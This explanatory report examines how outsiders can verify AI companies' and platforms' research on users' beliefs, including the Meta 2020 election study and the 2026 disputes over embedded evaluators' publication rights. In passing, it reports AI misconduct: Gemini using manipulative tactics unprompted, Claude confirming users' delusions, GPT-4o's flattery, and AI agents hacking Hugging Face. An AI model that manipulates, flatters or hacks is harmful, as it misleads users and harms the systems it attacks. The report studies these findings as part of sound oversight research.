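In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. But the two groups' beliefs about policy did not differ significantly. The shares with strengthened beliefs were 56.2% and 55.1%, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +6 percentage points. The tactics could therefore have swayed another 5% of people without the study detecting it.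 The count of tactics is also uncertain, because another language model made it. That model was right on about 95% of clear cases but matched human raters on only 57% of a harder set.

These experiments show what Gemini can do when someone sets it up to persuade, not how it affects users by default. King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting may not predict behaviour in the real world. Results varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US.

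The paper allows more than a basic level 1 check, because it prints the counts behind each odds ratio and anyone can redo the division. Readers can't tell from the counts who dropped out, or whether the researchers excluded the right people. In a footnote to the results on individual tactics, Akbulut and colleagues report that they found and corrected a data-filtering error of this kind. They say they aim to release their data, which would allow a check at level 2.

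Outsiders can also repeat the study, because DeepMind has released the materials needed to run it. They don't need Google's user records, since the study used recruited participants. A team with enough money could write new questions, choose a better comparison group and recruit its own participants, as long as Google keeps the model available.

### Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations

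Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads someone to inaccurate beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. The first, which they call reality distortion, is the closest to an effect on beliefs.

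One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, failing to correct a minor factual error counted as mild, while confirming a delusion or making up information counted as severe. The team used Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises groups of similar conversations, to limit what staff saw of users' conversations.

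The model rated the potential for reality distortion as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, it detected signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on a conspiracy theory. Claude seldom invented the falsehood. More often, it confirmed a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves that users had asked it to confirm. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest. About 8% of them had a moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

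An overly agreeable chatbot would produce this pattern, but the study can't show how much Claude changed anyone's beliefs. It has no comparison group, and a user who tells Claude that their colleagues are spying on them probably believed it already. Sharma and colleagues say they mostly measured the potential for harm, and they list randomised trials among the work still to be done. They also cite a trial by OpenAI and MIT, but that trial studied emotional well-being.

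The ratings are uncertain too. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-step scale, since a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one step on all but the severe ones. With harms this rare, even a few false alarms matter. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe, that alone would produce the reported 0.076%. The rates could also be too low, because the screening step lost about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, and people who come to believe something false rarely return to tell Claude. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

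The researchers also looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. They couldn't tell whether the new models caused the rise, because different people might have been leaving ratings or users might have become more willing to confide in Claude. If Anthropic had kept a random group of users on the older model, it could have separated the effect of the new models from these other possible changes.

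Anthropic used rated conversations for this analysis because it keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. An outsider who gained access a year later might therefore find that the data behind the main result no longer existed.

In the most awkward finding for Anthropic, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, and found that it did not reliably give higher scores to replies that avoided the problem. Similarly, OpenAI's approval measures failed to detect GPT‑4o's flattery.

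Outsiders can check the study only at level 1, but they can apply its method to other conversations because Anthropic has published its rating prompts. Two of the four authors work outside Anthropic, but their involvement doesn't amount to an independent check because, according to the paper, Sharma, who was at Anthropic, designed and carried out all the experimental analysis.

### OpenAI's test for political bias

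OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions of a question for each of 100 topics. The wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. One neutral question is about the role of the US border with Mexico in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged versions include the phrase "racist border militarization" or the claim that the country is being invaded.

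GPT‑5 thinking, an OpenAI model, graded the replies from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. The two GPT‑5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT‑4o. Bias was low for neutral and mildly slanted questions, moderate for charged ones, and highest for charged liberal ones. In a separate sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias.

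The 0.01% figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and computer code, and OpenAI says it is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions. If 1% of responses concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that up to 1% of the political ones were biased.

None of these scores measures a change in users' beliefs. A one-sided reply may not persuade a sceptical reader, and a carefully balanced one may change the mind of someone who had heard only one side. The test could show that a new tone made ChatGPT more likely to amplify its users' politics, but finding out whether those users' beliefs had changed would still require asking them.

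GPT‑5 thinking also graded its own replies, so it may have missed faults it tends to make. Outsiders can't repeat the test exactly from the post because it includes only sample questions and a simplified version of the grading instructions. They can ask ChatGPT similar questions and use a different grader, but the estimate for real traffic depends on conversations only OpenAI holds. Anthropic says it has reported its own assessments of political bias for each model since February 2025, using pairs of prompts. These assessments also measure what the chatbot writes.

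### The case for in-house research

The best argument for leaving this research to providers is that nobody else can do much of it. Detecting a half-point shift takes survey answers from 78,400 people, nearly eight times as many as DeepMind recruited. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can invite that many without paying a recruitment firm. It can also change the chatbot's default tone for a random group of users who go on using it for their own purposes, whereas recruits know they are in a study and discuss topics the researchers assign.

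Studying rare harms requires even more data. Guo's *MIT Technology Review* article *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, an independent project that has pooled 24,521 chatbot conversations. If severe reality distortion were as common there as in Anthropic's sample, the collection would contain about 19 cases, compared with over 1,100 in Anthropic's.

Privacy is another reason to keep the work in-house. The conversations that matter most are often the ones users would least want a stranger to read. Sharma and colleagues found people telling Claude about abuse, suicidal thoughts and financial collapse. A provider that has promised confidentiality would break that promise by giving such conversations to any academic who asked. Privacy restrictions limited even Anthropic's own researchers to analysing one conversation at a time.

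Providers can also act on what they learn. DeepMind used its manipulation experiments to test Gemini 3 Pro as part of its safety framework, and OpenAI says it built its political test to track and improve its models. An outside team might take a year to publish a finding, and by then the provider may have replaced the model.

Providers have also published findings that they could have withheld to protect their reputations. Anthropic reported that its users tend to approve of the conversations that may be worst for them. DeepMind reported that its model used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of replies about policy, even when it wasn't instructed to.

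### What outsiders can't corroborate

Anka Reuel, a computer science PhD candidate at Stanford who co-leads the AI Observatory, objects that outsiders have to trust the data companies publish on how people use their chatbots. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," she told Guo. She was not discussing belief experiments. She has some stake in the argument because her project offers an alternative to the companies' reports.

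Her objection applies most directly to Anthropic's rates and to OpenAI's estimate for real traffic. If another collection of conversations gave a different rate, Anthropic could reply that its users were different, and nobody outside the company could tell whether that explained the gap. The objection applies less to DeepMind's study, which others can rerun with their own participants.

The scale of a provider's data is a good reason for the provider to run the experiment, but it also makes the result harder for anyone else to reproduce, so it doesn't answer Reuel's concern. The unflattering findings don't fully answer it either. They are more believable because the companies had reason to hold them back, but readers can't tell from them what else the companies found. Even DeepMind's relatively open paper mentions early versions of its experiments and uses transcripts from them to test the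 automatic judge, but its main results cover only the final nine.

Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold data, but it applies more to some records than others. Anthropic couldn't let outsiders recheck its ratings without giving them some way to analyse private conversations. By contrast, a level 2 check of the tone experiment needs only each user's group and their answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Those answers can also be sensitive, especially on politics, but they don't contain anything the user told the chatbot.

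## Pre-registered joint studies by academics and companies

In a joint study, a company runs an experiment on its own users, while outside academics choose which outcomes to measure and how to analyse them. In the tone experiment, the provider would still change the chatbot for a random group of users, which only it can do, but the academics would write the survey questions.

The best-documented example is the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. Researchers at Meta and outside academics planned it in the spring and summer of 2020 and ran it around that year's presidential election. They set out to write 17 papers, and journals published the first four in July 2023. The study concerned social media rather than chatbots, but several of its experiments used the design the tone experiment needs. The researchers changed a live product for randomly chosen users, then surveyed those users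 and a comparison group about their beliefs.

### Who decided what

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that he sat in on 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and read the team's emails and drafts. His account and the published papers show how Meta and the academics divided control.

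| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which changes to test | The academics, but Meta ruled out anything that needed a newly invented feature |
| Outcomes and analysis plan | The lead academic authors had the final say |
| Running the analysis on individual users' records | Meta's researchers |
| Which papers to finish first | Both sides, with Meta's researchers guiding the discussion |
| Privacy and legal review | Meta |
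| Wording of the papers | The lead academic authors |
| Whether to publish | The academics; Meta had agreed that it could not block a result |
| Costs | Meta paid for the study, and the academics took no money for their work |

The academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they never had the raw data on their own computers. Academics who work with social media companies often get raw data by becoming temporary employees. The election team declined to do this because it wanted no financial tie to Meta, so it could not recompute the results itself during the study.

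The rule against payment covered only this project. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), the paper on deactivating accounts, discloses that nine of its academic authors had other financial relationships with Meta, such as grants, fees, consulting work or shares. The nine include the project's two academic leaders, Natalie Stroud and Joshua Tucker.

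### What a registered plan prevents

Allcott and colleagues registered their plan on 22 September 2020, the day before Meta began deactivating accounts. They updated it on 3 November, the day before the main follow-up survey opened. The plan specified the outcomes, subgroups, equation to estimate and treatment of missing data, and it included empty versions of the main tables.

In one of their results, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one, by 0.031 standard deviations (p = 0.049). A researcher free to choose the test afterwards could have called this significant. But the pre-registered plan required a correction for the number of outcomes tested, and the corrected figure was 0.189, well above the threshold of 0.05. The same correction applied to the result on votes for Donald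 Trump discussed earlier.

Registration also limits the search for subgroup effects. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) registered 272 subgroup estimates for the main outcomes of their experiment on politically like-minded content, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. If the intervention had no effect on anyone, about 14 of these estimates would still reach p < 0.05 by chance, and could be reported selectively as alarming or reassuring findings. After correction for multiple comparisons, none was significant.

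Pre-registration binds a company in the same way. If Meta had replaced an awkward outcome with a more convenient one, anyone could have seen the switch by comparing the paper with the public plan.

### What a registered plan leaves open

A registered plan contains only the questions that both sides agreed to ask. Wagner told Hendrix that some of the academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation or false beliefs, but that Meta didn't allow it. Someone reading the registered plans couldn't tell which experiments Meta had turned down. Similarly, a provider might agree to test its chatbot's tone but not its memory of past conversations, and the study could be faultless and still miss the larger effect.

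Ethical concerns can also limit which questions a study can answer. Nyhan and colleagues reduced people's exposure to like-minded content rather than increasing it, to avoid making anyone more extreme. They acknowledge that increasing exposure may not have the opposite effect of reducing it, so their experiment can't rule out that seeing more such content polarises people.

Registration also doesn't remove the advantage a company gets from private trial runs, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn about. Meta had studied many similar questions internally, and its researchers told Wagner they thought the experiments on people's feeds were the least likely to show large effects. The academics had their own good reasons to run those experiments, though.

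Finally, the plan bound the researchers but did not require Meta to leave Facebook's ordinary feed unchanged during the experiments. This became the most serious dispute about the study.

### Three experiments and their results

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested the effects of the algorithm that ranks posts on Facebook and Instagram. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave randomly chosen, consenting users a feed with the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the usual feed. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, their political attitudes didn't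 detectably change.

Nyhan and colleagues ran their experiment over the same three months with 23,377 Facebook users. A Meta classifier estimated whether each user, and each friend, group or page they followed, leaned liberal or conservative. For half the participants, Facebook then moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. These posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what these participants saw. Posts from the other side made up less than half the difference, rising from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from politically mixed sources made up the rest.

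The team found no significant effect on any of its eight main measures of attitudes and beliefs, including belief in false claims. It could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. That is three points on the 0–100 scale from the tone experiment, with a standard deviation of 25, so a null result like this would not rule out a half-point shift.

For affective polarisation, however, the study could detect an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations, or about half a point. The standard formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.037 standard deviations for 23,377 people in two equal groups. The study could probably detect a smaller effect because it surveyed people both before and after the experiment. Feelings about political parties are stable, so earlier answers predict most of the differences between people, and the analysis can remove those differences before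 it compares the groups.

Allcott and colleagues studied what happens when people stop using the platforms altogether. They paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The main sample contained 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users.

In the joint study, the comparison group also quit for a week, so the groups differed only in how long they stayed off. This was a precaution against expectation effects, which Meta gave as its reason for stopping Project Mercury. The study's researchers say the design limits the problem but can't eliminate it, because participants still knew they were in an experiment.

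Leaving either platform had no significant effect on polarisation or on trust in the election. For people's positions on political issues, the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations, or one point on the tone experiment's scale. An earlier deactivation experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found a reduction of 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that one platform matters less in a presidential election because people get so much political information elsewhere, or that the choice of issues explains the different results.

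Leaving Facebook changed people's knowledge more than their attitudes. Those who left became 0.098 standard deviations worse at telling real news events from invented ones. They also seemed to become 0.042 better at telling true statements from false ones that were circulating at the time, but this was not significant after correction. The overall knowledge score, which combined these two measures with a third on the candidates' policies, fell by a non-significant 0.033. Someone who saw only that score would conclude that leaving Facebook hardly affected what people knew. A chatbot could likewise teach its users both more facts and more falsehoods, so a belief experiment needs to report the two separately.

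### Consent, linked records and the archive

Meta placed invitations to the deactivation study at the top of 10.6 million Facebook users' feeds. Of these users, 673,388 clicked, and 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate. After the researchers removed light users and those who didn't finish the first survey or couldn't be matched to Meta's records, 19,857 remained, or about one in 534 of those invited. They were more liberal than Facebook users in general and more engaged with civic content. The researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups to correct for these differences, but weighting can't correct for any unmeasured differences between people who will give up Facebook for $150 and other users.

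A study of a chatbot's tone would require much less of people, so more of them might agree to take part. But the sample would still include only people who consented, and someone who relies on a chatbot for reassurance every night may be less willing than others to let researchers examine how it affects them.

Allcott and colleagues linked the survey answers of everyone in the main sample to Meta's logs of how much they used the platforms, and linked participants' answers to state voting records and public lists of campaign donations. This let them check whether people had stayed off Facebook and whether they had voted, instead of relying on what people reported. In the Facebook study, 5,691 participants also let the researchers track which news and social media apps they used.

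Participants could withdraw their data until February 2023, when the team cut the link between survey responses and identities. The de-identified data then went to the Social Media Archive at the University of Michigan. Outside researchers can apply to analyse the data inside a controlled computer system if an ethics board has approved the project and their university signs an agreement. Nyhan and colleagues report that the archive's staff answer requests within two to four weeks and that Meta doesn't decide who gets access.

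This allows a check at level 2, recomputing the published results from user-level data. Decisions made in 2020 limit how useful the data are. Under the consent form, they can be used only for research on elections, to validate the study's findings or to answer a legally required ethics inquiry, so a researcher can't use them to study loneliness. The archive also depends on Meta's measurements. Meta used its own classifiers to label sources as like-minded and posts as uncivil, and its partner fact-checkers decided which statements in the knowledge test were false. An outsider can repeat the calculations with these labels but would need the original posts to check whether the labels were right.

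### "Independence by permission"

Wagner judged the research rigorous, carefully checked and trustworthy, but he told Hendrix that it should not serve as a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". Times Higher Education reports that, in a commentary published in *Science* alongside the first papers, he wrote that this "is not independent at all".

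Wagner's main concern was that the academics didn't know what they could ask for. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. In one case, a team of academics asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that network data would have been possible, since another team on the project was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

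Wagner was also uneasy about the order of the papers. Meta's researchers suggested starting with the experiments on people's feeds, which they expected to show little. He said this could be read as an attempt to make the absence of dramatic harm the first big news, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*. But the experiments were also quicker to analyse and more attractive to leading journals, and the academics agreed to the order. Three of the four papers published in July 2023 reported changes to the feed that had no detectable effect on attitudes. The deactivation paper, with its suggestive result on votes, followed in May 2024, according to the list in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

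The academics' control over the papers did not extend to how Meta described them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the findings added to evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought Clegg had claimed more than the papers showed, and pointed out that no serious researcher had blamed social media alone. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* called the company's account a "self-serving distortion" that had succeeded in shaping the headlines. The academic leaders did stop Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out.

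The study's results are still much better evidence than a company report on the same questions would have been. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, several of the researchers, and Wagner himself, told reporters that Meta had provided virtually all the data they requested and hadn't tried to influence the research. Wagner also saw Meta's researchers argue openly about methods and lose some of those arguments. He doubts that the academics could have run these experiments any other way in 2020.

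A company that gives permission for one study can refuse it for the next. David Lazer, one of the academics on the project, complains in *Mark Zuckerberg's Immoderate Proposal* that Meta has not invited more independent research on the effects of its later changes to content moderation. This kind of independence covers only one study, on terms the company accepted when it expected to benefit from the credibility.

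### The emergency measures

The sharpest criticism of the results, made in September 2024, concerned the comparison group in the chronological-feed experiment. That group used Facebook's ordinary feed, to which Meta had made 63 emergency changes during the election period, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Meta called these changes "break-glass" measures. So for part of its run, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily adjusted to show less misinformation.

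Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, looked for signs of the emergency measures in another dataset released by Meta, which counted views of news articles across Facebook. From election day, 3 November 2020, until 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The original paper had reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the measures might account for a considerable part of this gap.

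A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures affected the result. Suppose the algorithmic feed would normally contain 100 untrustworthy items in a given amount of content, and the measures cut that by 24%, to 76. If 76 is 40.9% less than the chronological feed contained, the chronological feed had about 129. Without the measures, the algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22%, from 129 items to 100. This assumes the measures had their full effect throughout the experiment, but only 51 of its 91 days fell on or after 3 November. If they had no effect before then, the reduction would have been about 32%. On either assumption, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the difference would have been smaller than the paper reported.

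These figures combine two datasets that define "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated the news outlet, whereas the original study counted posts from users with repeated violations. The election may also have produced a surge of false stories, in which case the measures held back more of them than the 24% drop suggests.

The original authors replied in a letter, according to Courthouse News. Their paper had already acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system in place of Facebook's existing one. That is a fair point about the experiment. Chance still decided who got which feed, and both groups lived through the same election, so the comparison correctly estimates the effect of replacing the algorithm as Meta ran it that autumn. The problem is the study's broader conclusion, quoted by Bagchi and colleagues, that algorithms "may not be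 the root cause" of polarisation. Readers naturally took this to be about Facebook's usual algorithm, and nobody had told them that it was not in use throughout the study.

The two sides also disagree about disclosure. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. A later critique addressed to two of the project's academics, *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures. It also argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers and categories makes findings harder to replicate.

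Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company that knows researchers are watching could time such measures to influence a study, and that outsiders would struggle to detect it. They don't show that Meta did this, and fear of violence after the election is enough to explain the measures. The exact dates and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public, so even a researcher with access to the archive can't cleanly separate the weeks with the normal algorithm from the weeks without it.

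### The ChatGPT trial with the MIT Media Lab

The nearest precedent for a chatbot is the research on emotional use of ChatGPT that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025. A four-week trial randomly assigned 981 participants to use ChatGPT by text or voice and for different kinds of conversation. OpenAI also analysed how people were using the live product.

The trial measured well-being and dependence, including loneliness and how much people socialised, but not what they believed. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Since participants chose how much to use it, this pattern can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more.

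The trial would have been too small for the tone experiment even if it had asked about beliefs. With 981 people in two equal groups and a single survey, it would have had 80% power to detect a difference of about 4.5 points, nine times the half-point shift. The analysis of live use could cover far more people, but like Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, it lacks random assignment. The election study avoided both problems by running its experiments inside the product people were already using.

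### What a joint belief experiment should fix in advance

A provider and its academic partners could copy much of the election study's design for the tone experiment, most usefully the survey before the change. If opinions on nuclear power were as stable as feelings about political parties, about 21,000 people who answered both before and after would be enough to detect a half-point shift, compared with 78,400 who answered only once. Less stable beliefs would require more people. The partners should also run the second survey while the two groups' chatbots still have different tones, as Nyhan and colleagues did while their groups' feeds still differed.

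The academics should choose the topics and register them in a sealed plan, which the public and the provider's product teams can read only after the experiment ends. Otherwise, engineers who knew that nuclear power was a topic could make the chatbot more careful about it during the experiment, perhaps with good intentions. The plan should also list the requests the provider refused, because readers have no other way to learn about experiments that never took place.

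A chatbot changes too often for these precautions to be enough. The provider may replace the underlying model, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the chatbot before each conversation) or adjust a safety filter, and any of these can alter the tone. Suppose an update halfway through the experiment makes the holdout's version warmer too, shrinking the true difference between the groups from half a point to a quarter. With 39,200 answers per group, the chance of detecting the difference falls from 80% to about 29%, so even a large, registered and well-run study would probably report a null result.

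The provider can't promise to leave the chatbot unchanged for three months. For example, no research agreement should have delayed OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT‑4o update. The partners can instead agree to log every change to the model, the system prompt, the filters or the memory feature, recording the time, the groups affected and the full text or version number of what changed. The plan would specify in advance how to treat a major change. For example, the partners could survey a random part of each group just before and just after the change, and report the effect for each period separately.

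The plan should set a date by which the log, the assignment record and the survey answers all go to the archive. Meta's researchers and the academics published their first papers 31 months after the feed experiments ended. In that time, a provider would probably have retired the model being studied, and it may also have deleted the conversations unless both the consent form and the plan provided for keeping them.

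Outsiders would still have to trust that the log was complete, but they could test it. The academics could send the same few hundred questions to both versions every day, from accounts that the provider can't identify, and store the replies. If the holdout's replies became warmer on a day with no log entry, the academics would know to ask why. Nyhan and colleagues caught a fault in their own experiment in a similar way. They tracked what people saw each day, so they noticed that like-minded posts had returned to the treatment group's feeds on 2 and 3 November, the day before the election and election day, and traced the problem to Facebook's servers.

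## Publication guarantees and registers of experiments

Suppose the provider invites a university team into the tone experiment, and the team finds the half-point shift. The team's contract may forbid publication without the provider's consent, so the public may never hear of the result. The provider may also run the experiment alone and tell nobody, in which case outsiders would not know to ask for the result.

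A publication guarantee is a binding promise that outside researchers may publish their findings without the provider's approval, apart from stated exceptions. It doesn't cover experiments that never involved outside researchers. To learn of those, the public needs a register, a list in which companies must record every experiment of a certain kind that they run.

### The clauses of a publication guarantee

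Meta agreed that it could not block results from the 2020 election study. That promise alone leaves most of the difficult questions open, including how long a company may take to review a draft. A provider has good reasons to want a review period, since it may notice that the researchers have misunderstood how its system assigns users or that a quotation would identify someone. But a review with no time limit works as a veto, because the provider may retire the model before the review ends. In the tone experiment, the contract could give the provider 30 days to comment and then let the team publish, whether or not the provider has replied.

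The grounds for redaction matter more than the length of the review. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes a contract between an AI company and a firm that evaluates its models. The contract's wording can bar the firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a clause, the half-point estimate could count as confidential because the team calculated it from the provider's assignment record.

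A good contract therefore lists narrow grounds for redaction. Personal data is the easiest ground to apply, because a quoted conversation may identify a user but an average over 39,200 people reveals almost nothing about any of them. Security could justify cutting a prompt that makes the chatbot give dangerous instructions, though a study of tone would rarely contain one. Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the system prompt behind the warm tone may be commercially valuable and readers may also need it to understand what the experiment compared. The team could publish sample replies from both versions instead. The contract should also list what the provider can never redact: the estimate and its confidence interval, the number of users assigned to each group and the number surveyed, the wording of the questions, and the dates.

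Readers can't account for a missing passage unless they know it is missing. Researchers therefore need the right to say where they cut something, why they cut it, and whether their conclusion depends on it.

Someone also has to settle disagreements about what counts as a trade secret. If the provider decides alone, it may interpret the narrow grounds for removing material too broadly. A neutral person, such as a retired judge, could read the disputed passage in confidence and rule within a fortnight, while the researchers publish the rest.

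The hardest clause to write is the one that protects researchers from losing access after an unwelcome finding. A contract can stop the provider from cutting off a study halfway, but it can't oblige the provider to invite the same team back, so researchers who hope to return may soften their reports without anyone asking them to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies gave it "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, though it stands by its conclusions.

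Something similar happened when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. According to Reuters, they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

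Leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit much outside safety research, so researchers who work without an invitation risk a ban or even legal action, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor", a commitment not to punish good-faith evaluation. A publication guarantee for belief studies would need a similar clause covering the research team's ordinary accounts, since the team may use them to check that the two versions of the chatbot really differ.

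### The 2026 dispute over embedded evaluators

AI companies and their evaluators argued over many of these clauses in the autumn of 2026. These evaluators examine whether AI models are dangerous and whether companies manage the risks well. They don't study how chatbots affect users' beliefs, so their terms are only a precedent for belief studies.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the scheme, and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

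The evaluators wanted more detail. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published an open letter with its conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter called for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's own assessors have
- access to the board and other governing bodies
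- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators with different specialities at each company

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, and it had over 200 signatures by mid-October. The coalition's members had their own interest, since some were negotiating for this work.

On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Its two anonymous sources said that on 5 October the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. The parties had also discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time.

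Neither company's reply fully contradicts the report. Anthropic said that the report's description did not accurately characterise "all" of its discussions, so the description may be accurate for some of them. It also said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

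### What the companies have agreed since

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun working with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the permitted grounds for redaction.

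These terms are much better than a general confidentiality clause, but they do not appear to include a neutral arbiter, so METR can complain about a redaction but Anthropic can still leave it in place.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier, which gives similar publication rights and more access.

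A university team proposing a belief study would be new to Anthropic. If the company treated it like a new evaluator, the team would start with the weakest publication rights. Even METR's terms would not be enough for the tone experiment, because they exclude customer data, which includes both the assignment record and users' survey answers.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms announced by one of them, Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

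Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would cause trouble in a belief study. If an engineer mentioned that an update had made the holdout's chatbot warmer halfway through the tone experiment, a team under the same rule could publish that only with OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as answers to the daily test questions proposed for joint studies. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, the team could at least report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

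Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, seems to him to be doing contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some.

Financial dependence can weaken a guarantee even if its wording stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September,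 calls for independent evaluation but doesn't say how to conduct or fund it.

### Publishing a verdict without the evidence

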